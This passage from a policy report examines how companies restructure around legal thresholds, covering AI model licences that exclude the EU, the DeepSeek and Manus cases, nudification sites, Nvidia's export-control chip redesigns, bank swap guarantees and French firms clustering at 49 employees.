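Szpunar's views on training in general may matter more for firms deciding where to train. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining usually permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and does not use obvious pirate sites. If he is right, most developers have less to gain by leaving, which would mainly help those that want to ignore opt-outs or use pirated books. Developers also train abroad for cheaper electricity, and some Chinese firms do so to rent chips they cannot buy at home, so the location of a training run is poor evidence of copyright avoidance.

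### Licences that exclude Europe

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can try to stay out of the EU by contract. In September 2024, Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 withheld the licence for the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion did not apply to end users of products containing those models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the exclusion, which covered the whole family because all its models were multimodal.

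Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models, including a video generator from December 2024 and a language model from June 2025, do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. They also forbid licensees to use the models' output there. Tencent kept these terms for HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025.

The AI Act probably does not fully explain either exclusion. When Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main dispute at the time was over data protection and its use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training. Tencent also excludes the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act.

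The difference between the two licences could determine who owes a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission, if a company builds a model first supplied outside the EU into a system for the EU market, the model's maker is normally still its provider. But if the maker has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems meant for the EU, the company building the system becomes the model's provider instead.

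Meta's wording does not seem to meet that standard. An American company may build a Llama 4 product and sell it to Europeans, so the wording restricts who can hold a licence but does not keep the model out of the EU market. Tencent's wording fits it much better, because it excludes the territory and even the output.

### A twelve-person firm in Lyon

Suppose a software company in Lyon, with 12 employees and €2 million in annual revenue, downloads an image-and-text model and builds an app that writes descriptions for estate agents. The company does no training of its own. Training the model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for it to count as a general-purpose model but not enough for it to be presumed to pose systemic risk.

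| The model's licence | Likely provider of the model | The firm's position |
|---|---|---|
| Open to European firms | The maker | Responsible for its app |
| Excludes European firms but allows products for European users | Probably the maker | No licence; responsible for its app |
| Excludes all use in the EU | Probably the firm | No licence; responsible for its app and the model |

In the last case, the firm would owe technical documentation on how somebody else trained and tested the model, a copyright policy, and a summary of training data it has never seen. Neither of the usual reliefs applies. A company that becomes a provider by exceeding the one-third threshold for modifications must document only its own changes, but the Lyon firm has changed nothing and is the provider of the entire model. The open-source exemption is unavailable because the European Commission requires that anyone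 interested can obtain and use the model, which a licence that excludes a continent does not allow.

The firm's only sensible choice is to use a different model. The maximum fine for a model provider of this size is €15 million, more than seven times the firm's revenue. A regulator would be unlikely to ask for anything near that, but the model's maker could also bring a claim against the firm for using it without permission. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the firm would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

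The firm might benefit from doubt about whether the Commission's rule applies. The Commission wrote it for a model that changes hands outside the EU, but here an employee in Lyon downloads the files directly from a public website. The Commission also treats uploading a model for download "on the Union market" as placing it on that market. The firm could argue that the maker did this by leaving the files accessible from Europe, regardless of its licence terms. The maker would reply that it had not offered the model to Europeans. The guidelines don't resolve this, but the maker could avoid the argument by blocking downloads from Europe.

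The result is awkward because a duty meant for the developer, which knows the model, falls on a company that knows almost nothing about it. But the alternative would make developers responsible in territories they had tried in good faith to exclude.

### Leaving a market and serving it from out of reach

A company that stops supplying Europe complies with the AI Act, even if it leaves only because of the Act. Slaughter and May expects some providers to delay features or whole products for European customers, partly because running a separate version of a model for each region takes a lot of computing power. A provider can instead apply a European rule everywhere, as Anthropic did when it began watermarking its models' text worldwide.

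A company that keeps its European customers but has no staff or assets in Europe still owes the duties, though authorities can't easily make it comply. The penalty F in the inequality from the first section may be very large in law but close to zero in practice, because nobody can collect it. Authorities then have to act through other companies, or through people they can reach.

The simplest way to tell whether a company has withdrawn from a territory is to check whether it still takes money or data from people there. A website notice barring Europeans is weak evidence of withdrawal if the service still accepts their payments. Blocking European internet addresses is better evidence, though some users will get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere.

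### DeepSeek and the Italian regulator

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025, but the company and its servers were in China. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, demanded to know what personal data DeepSeek collected, for what purposes, and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

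The dispute concerned the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, since the AI Act's duties for model makers had not yet begun. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, a narrower test than the AI Act's, according to *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2*. DeepSeek's position was still hard to defend because Italians had been able to download and use its app.

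DeepSeek was already outside the EU, rather than moving anything there to escape the law, and it relied on its location when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to it. The app stores proved the most useful means of restricting access. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores around the time of the Garante's inquiry, which stopped most new users from installing it but did not stop existing users from using it.

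A second Italian authority, the competition regulator, opened a case in June 2025 over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but within a year it accepted an Italian regulator's conditions, perhaps because it wanted to keep its European users.

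Neither case removed DeepSeek's models from Europe. The company publishes the models' parameters under a licence without territorial limits, so a European firm can run them on its own servers without sending data to China. Under the Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek would normally remain the models' provider because it hasn't excluded the EU.

### Manus leaves China

A start-up with teams in Beijing and Wuhan developed Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and building websites. In the summer of 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, took some of its engineers there and laid off many of the others. It also stopped offering the service in China. At the end of December Meta announced it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

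China's rules on public AI services stopped applying to Manus after its departure because it no longer served people in mainland China. In that respect, the withdrawal was lawful. Those rules were probably not the main reason for the move, since a Singaporean company could use American models and attract American investors more easily than a Chinese one could.

Moving the headquarters did not settle which country could control the technology. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

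China still had power over the deal because Manus had developed its technology there and some of its leaders were within China's reach. A start-up can move its registered office in weeks, but that doesn't change where the first version of its software was written. Founders who want the option of leaving may therefore set up abroad before they build anything, which would leave much less for export rules to cover.

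The case is a poor guide to how European or American regulators could act. They have no comparable practice of stopping founders at the border, and China was controlling the sale of a company, not the safety of its product. But the case does show that relocation can fail even when a company moves its headquarters, staff and customers.

### Nudification sites

A nudification site uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image. Many operators hide behind shell companies and replaceable web addresses, often outside the victim's country. They have little to gain from looking for loopholes in a law because they can ignore it.

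San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, including some based abroad. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. That is a better result than people usually expect against foreign websites, but operators can block Californians and still serve people elsewhere, or close one site and open another.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for not checking the ages of visitors to its nudification site, and another £5,000 for not answering a request for information. The site had by then blocked British visitors. Ofcom relied on a duty to keep children away from pornography. That duty protects young visitors but not the people in the pictures, so a site with perfect age checks would meet it while producing the same images.

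As Slaughter and May note, EU legislators added nudification apps to the AI Act's prohibited practices during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The market test covers a foreign site that sells to Europeans, and the output test may also cover one whose images people use in Europe. The ban is only a few days old, so it is too early to judge its effect. Its legal scope looks wide enough, but the operators will be hard to find.

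Cutting off payments may be the most effective way to act against sites that charge for images. An operator can replace a blocked web address for a few dollars, but it has more trouble replacing an account that lets it accept cards. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general urged payment platforms and search engines to do more against tools for making sexual deepfakes. Another way is to block the operators' advertising. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising a nudification app on Facebook and Instagram, where its ads had repeatedly got past Meta's review. Payment companies and these platforms have offices, assets and reputations that the operators lack. Cutting off payments does not work against free tools or software that people run on their own computers.

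## What firms did at earlier thresholds: chips, swaps and staff numbers

No AI law has been in force long enough to show how firms restructure once complying costs them money, so the evidence comes from older rules. Yew and colleagues cite a Chrysler car whose dimensions made it a "light truck" under US environmental rules. Firms' responses are better documented in three other fields. Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to stay under US export limits, US banks moved derivatives trades to foreign subsidiaries, and French firms kept their workforce, or at least their declared workforce, just below 50 employees.

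### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

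Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it slowed the link on the newer H100 and sold that version as the H800. Neither modification changed the processing score. Slower links hamper large training runs, which spread the work over many chips, but engineers can partly compensate in software. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

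In October 2023 the bureau stopped counting link speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a manufacturer could have split a product into several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, and sold them for use together. Weaker data-centre chips also came under control if they had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

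Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, so it was below both of the lower limits.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
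| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Would have been free to sell | Free to sell until April 2025 |

The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but faster memory. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering users, so the H20 was good for running models but poor for training them. The 2023 rule didn't count memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

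These moves were easy because Nvidia could switch off or slow down parts of chips it already made, and because the limits were published numbers that engineers could design to. The bureau took about 11 months to restrict the A800 and about 17 to restrict the H20. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day".

Since then, the limits have mattered less than the US government's willingness to grant licences. President Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications individually, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than six times the H20's. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25%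 tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

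The chip case is the clearest observed example of redesign around a threshold, but it probably overstates what AI developers would do. An export control blocks a sale, so a redesigned chip wins back a market worth billions. SB 53 mostly requires paperwork, and few developers would weaken a model to avoid that. Training compute is also harder to check, because nobody can measure it from a finished model the way a buyer can test a chip's speed. However, Nvidia had to make its chips worse to get below the limits, while a developer with a more efficient training method can stay below a compute threshold without weakening its model.

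The finding about how quickly the bureau responded probably applies more readily to other cases. The bureau could change its limits by issuing a rule, without a vote in Congress, yet it left each redesigned chip on sale for about a year or longer. California would probably be slower because it needs a new bill for each change.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. For years, the export rules dealt mainly with where chips were shipped and who received them, and did little to stop this. The customer has to restructure almost nothing, since it signs a cloud contract instead of buying the chip.

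The bureau asked for public comments on the problem in October 2023 but did not issue a rule until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop firms from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

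Computing is significant above a combined processing score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each. Data centres that already provide more than this to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them, but it exempts many American-owned buyers.

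The drafters anticipated several ways around the threshold. The rule adds "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't escape it by splitting one facility into several small ones that share work over a network. A change of use also needs a licence, so an operator can't buy chips for European customers and later use them for Chinese customers without a licence. But an operator could still run sites that are really separate, each with 700 H200s for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises firms with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest. A start-up that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did, may also fall outside the test if it has no Chinese parent.

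Some of the earlier rentals that looked like lawful avoidance may turn out to have been illegal evasion. The bureau makes claims about the legal status of past deployments, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable".

The parallel with AI duties is closest where a law depends on delivery but the customer doesn't need the product delivered. The AI Act's output test already covers some of these arrangements, but the export rules had nothing similar for computing power until last month. However, a cloud company can see who pays for its chips, while the provider of a hiring tool may not know where its output is used.

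### A rule on affiliates that lasted six weeks

The bureau also keeps an Entity List, which names foreign companies that can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. The list dates from 1997, and for most of its history it did not automatically cover a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore buy through a subsidiary that the bureau hadn't named. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025), a law firm's note, calls this a loophole that let foreign companies get around the restrictions.

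On 29 September 2025 the bureau extended the controls to any entity in which one or more listed companies together own at least 50%. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) traces the test to the Treasury's long-standing rule for economic sanctions. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip buyer and another owns 25%, the rule covers the buyer. If the second company cuts its stake to 19%, the total falls to 49% and the rule no longer applies. A test based on control, like the one in SB 53, is vaguer but harder to escape by selling a few shares.

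The rule applied for only six weeks. The United States suspended it from 10 November 2025, and in exchange China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, according to National Law Review. The suspension was due to end after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends it to 10 January 2027. So far, diplomacy rather than restructuring has stopped the rule, and nobody has had time to see whether companies would sell stakes to get below 50%.

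### Banks that stopped guaranteeing their subsidiaries

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for variable ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required banks to report their swaps and to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms. Congress also worried about offshore trades, because the insurer AIG had nearly collapsed over trades made by its London office.

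The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator for most swaps, had to decide which foreign trades the Act covered. Under its July 2013 guidance, coverage depended mainly on whether an American parent guaranteed the foreign subsidiary (Greenberger, 2019). This looked like a sound place to attach legal duties, because almost every swap contract then carried a promise that the parent in New York would pay if the subsidiary couldn't, according to the Reuters investigation *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015).

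Only an explicit promise counted as a guarantee. Suppose an American bank's London subsidiary sells a swap to a German insurer. If the contract includes the parent's guarantee, the American trading rules apply. The bank can avoid most of them by deleting the guarantee, even though the payments stay the same. Bank staff in the United States negotiated and executed some of these unguaranteed trades before assigning them to the foreign subsidiary.

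A European derivatives lawyer told Levinson that the five largest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. US banks' monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps appeared to fall from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as much as before, but their London subsidiaries' trades now counted as European in the data. By December 2014, some US swaps markets had lost 95% of their volume.

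The banks paid little beyond legal fees. Investors told Levinson that prices barely changed, even though clients took on more risk when they lost the parent's guarantee. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank. Both K and L in the first section's inequality were small. The banks had also prepared early. In March 2012, more than a year before the final guidance, Goldman Sachs asked its clients for permission to move their trades between its subsidiaries.

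The derivatives trade association, ISDA, gave a more innocent explanation in its reply, *Summer Reading* (2015). It pointed out that trades with American clients had to follow Dodd-Frank wherever the bank booked them, and that foreign clients already had their own countries' rules to follow and didn't want a second set. Bank executives added that European trading venues were refusing to deal with them for fear of coming under the CFTC's authority. These are fair reasons for wanting to escape the rule, but in giving them the industry conceded that banks removed the guarantees because of it.

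It is unclear whether the change reduced the risk to the United States. A banking lobby argued that it did, because the parent was formally no longer required to rescue its London subsidiary. Some regulators doubted that a large bank would let a subsidiary fail. If they were right, the risk remained, but only a crisis would show whether the parent would step in.

The CFTC began hearing about the practice in early 2014, and that July it asked five banks for details, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015 it proposed applying one part of the rules, on collateral, to the foreign subsidiaries. A broader proposal in October 2016 would have closed the gap, but the commission had not adopted it when the administration changed in January 2017. It adopted a narrower rule in 2020, seven years after the guidance. The commission had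 the legal power to act sooner, because Dodd-Frank expressly let it reach foreign trades meant to evade the Act.

An AI company can't copy this move directly. The banks' foreign clients were outside the American rules once the guarantee was gone, but the AI Act would still cover a vendor that sold to French customers through a subsidiary in Singapore. The move is more comparable to changing a document that determines who has duties under the Act. A model licence that excludes Europe, or terms that forbid using an assistant for hiring, can shift a provider's duties to another company about as easily as a bank could delete a guarantee. The European Commission insists that such exclusions match the rest of the provider's conduct, a kind of condition that the CFTC's guidance lacked.

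### French firms with 49 employees

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff, among other duties. Tax records show many more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily as firm size increases, following a power law. In France, they found a bulge just below 50 employees, a valley just above it, and then a second curve parallel to the first but lower. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and each manager decides whether growing past 49 employees is worth the cost. They used the size of the bulge, the width of the valley and the drop in the curve to infer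 how costly managers think the duties are.

Their main estimates come from about 200,000 manufacturing firms in 2000. For a firm with n employees, where n is at least 50, the annual cost is

(0.023 × n − 0.941) × one average wage

The duties that begin at 50 employees have the same effect as adding 2.3% to the cost of labour, less a fixed amount. At 50 employees, the cost is about a fifth of one worker's wage, or roughly €6,700. A firm that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 58 employees does better to stop at 49. Firms just below the threshold are also unusually productive, which suggests that some capable firms are limiting their growth to stay under it. The modelled loss to the whole economy is 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

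The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. Other values from the literature put it between 0.7% and 5.9%. The firms also reported their own headcount, which is a more serious problem.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked the tax returns against payroll records, which list every employee and are hard to falsify. When they recalculated each firm's workforce from these records using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms misreport their headcount in either direction, often through carelessness, but the share that under-report jumps from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Carelessness wouldn't explain why firms with 50 employees are especially likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that each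 declares exactly 49.

Firms can under-report their headcount on the tax form at little risk, because the figure doesn't affect their taxes and a wrong one carries no tax penalty. The legal headcount for works councils uses a different definition, based on full-time equivalents over many months, which even the firm may find hard to calculate. Unions and employees therefore rely on the declared figure, often the only one they can find. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passes 49, but hardly changes when the actual workforce does.

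Garicano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They got similar estimates from payroll data, because their result depends more on the lower curve above 50 than on the spike at 49. They also noted that the official full-time figures left out almost a quarter of jobs. But Askenazy and colleagues rebuilt the figures with those jobs included. The working paper behind their brief, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, reports that the lasting drop above 50 is also missing when they reconstruct firm size from payroll data. This is strong evidence against reading the tax figures as a record of firms that refused to grow, and it makes the 3.4% estimate look much too high.

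Firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others afterwards. Most of the visible clustering therefore seems to come from firms changing the headcount they report, not their actual size. A firm that stops hiring at 49 avoids the duties lawfully. A firm with 53 employees that declares 49 and sets up no works council has changed only the number it reports, and if its legal headcount is also above the threshold, it is breaking the law. Both firms appear in the tax data with 49 employees, and researchers could tell them apart only because a second record existed.

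French government statisticians had noticed the mismatch by 2010, but in 2022 Askenazy and colleagues were still recommending that the state check firm sizes against payroll data. The 2019 PACTE law instead applies some duties, including profit-sharing, only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. This gives firms less reason to hide a temporary rise in staff, but it also delays the duties for firms that have grown permanently.

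Firms calculate their own training compute, just as French firms calculate their own headcount. A regulator that saw many models just below 10^25 FLOP would not know whether laboratories had used less compute or undercounted it. Cloud companies' usage records could provide a check, as the payroll data did in France. California's revenue threshold is less open to misreporting because auditors usually check firms' accounts.

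AI laboratories differ from the French firms in ways that weaken the comparison. France has thousands of companies near 50 employees, and inspectors pay little attention to any one of them. Few laboratories train models near the compute thresholds. Journalists and competitors watch those laboratories closely, and a false figure can bring a large fine. New York City's employers are more like the French firms, because they are numerous and long had little to fear from inspectors.
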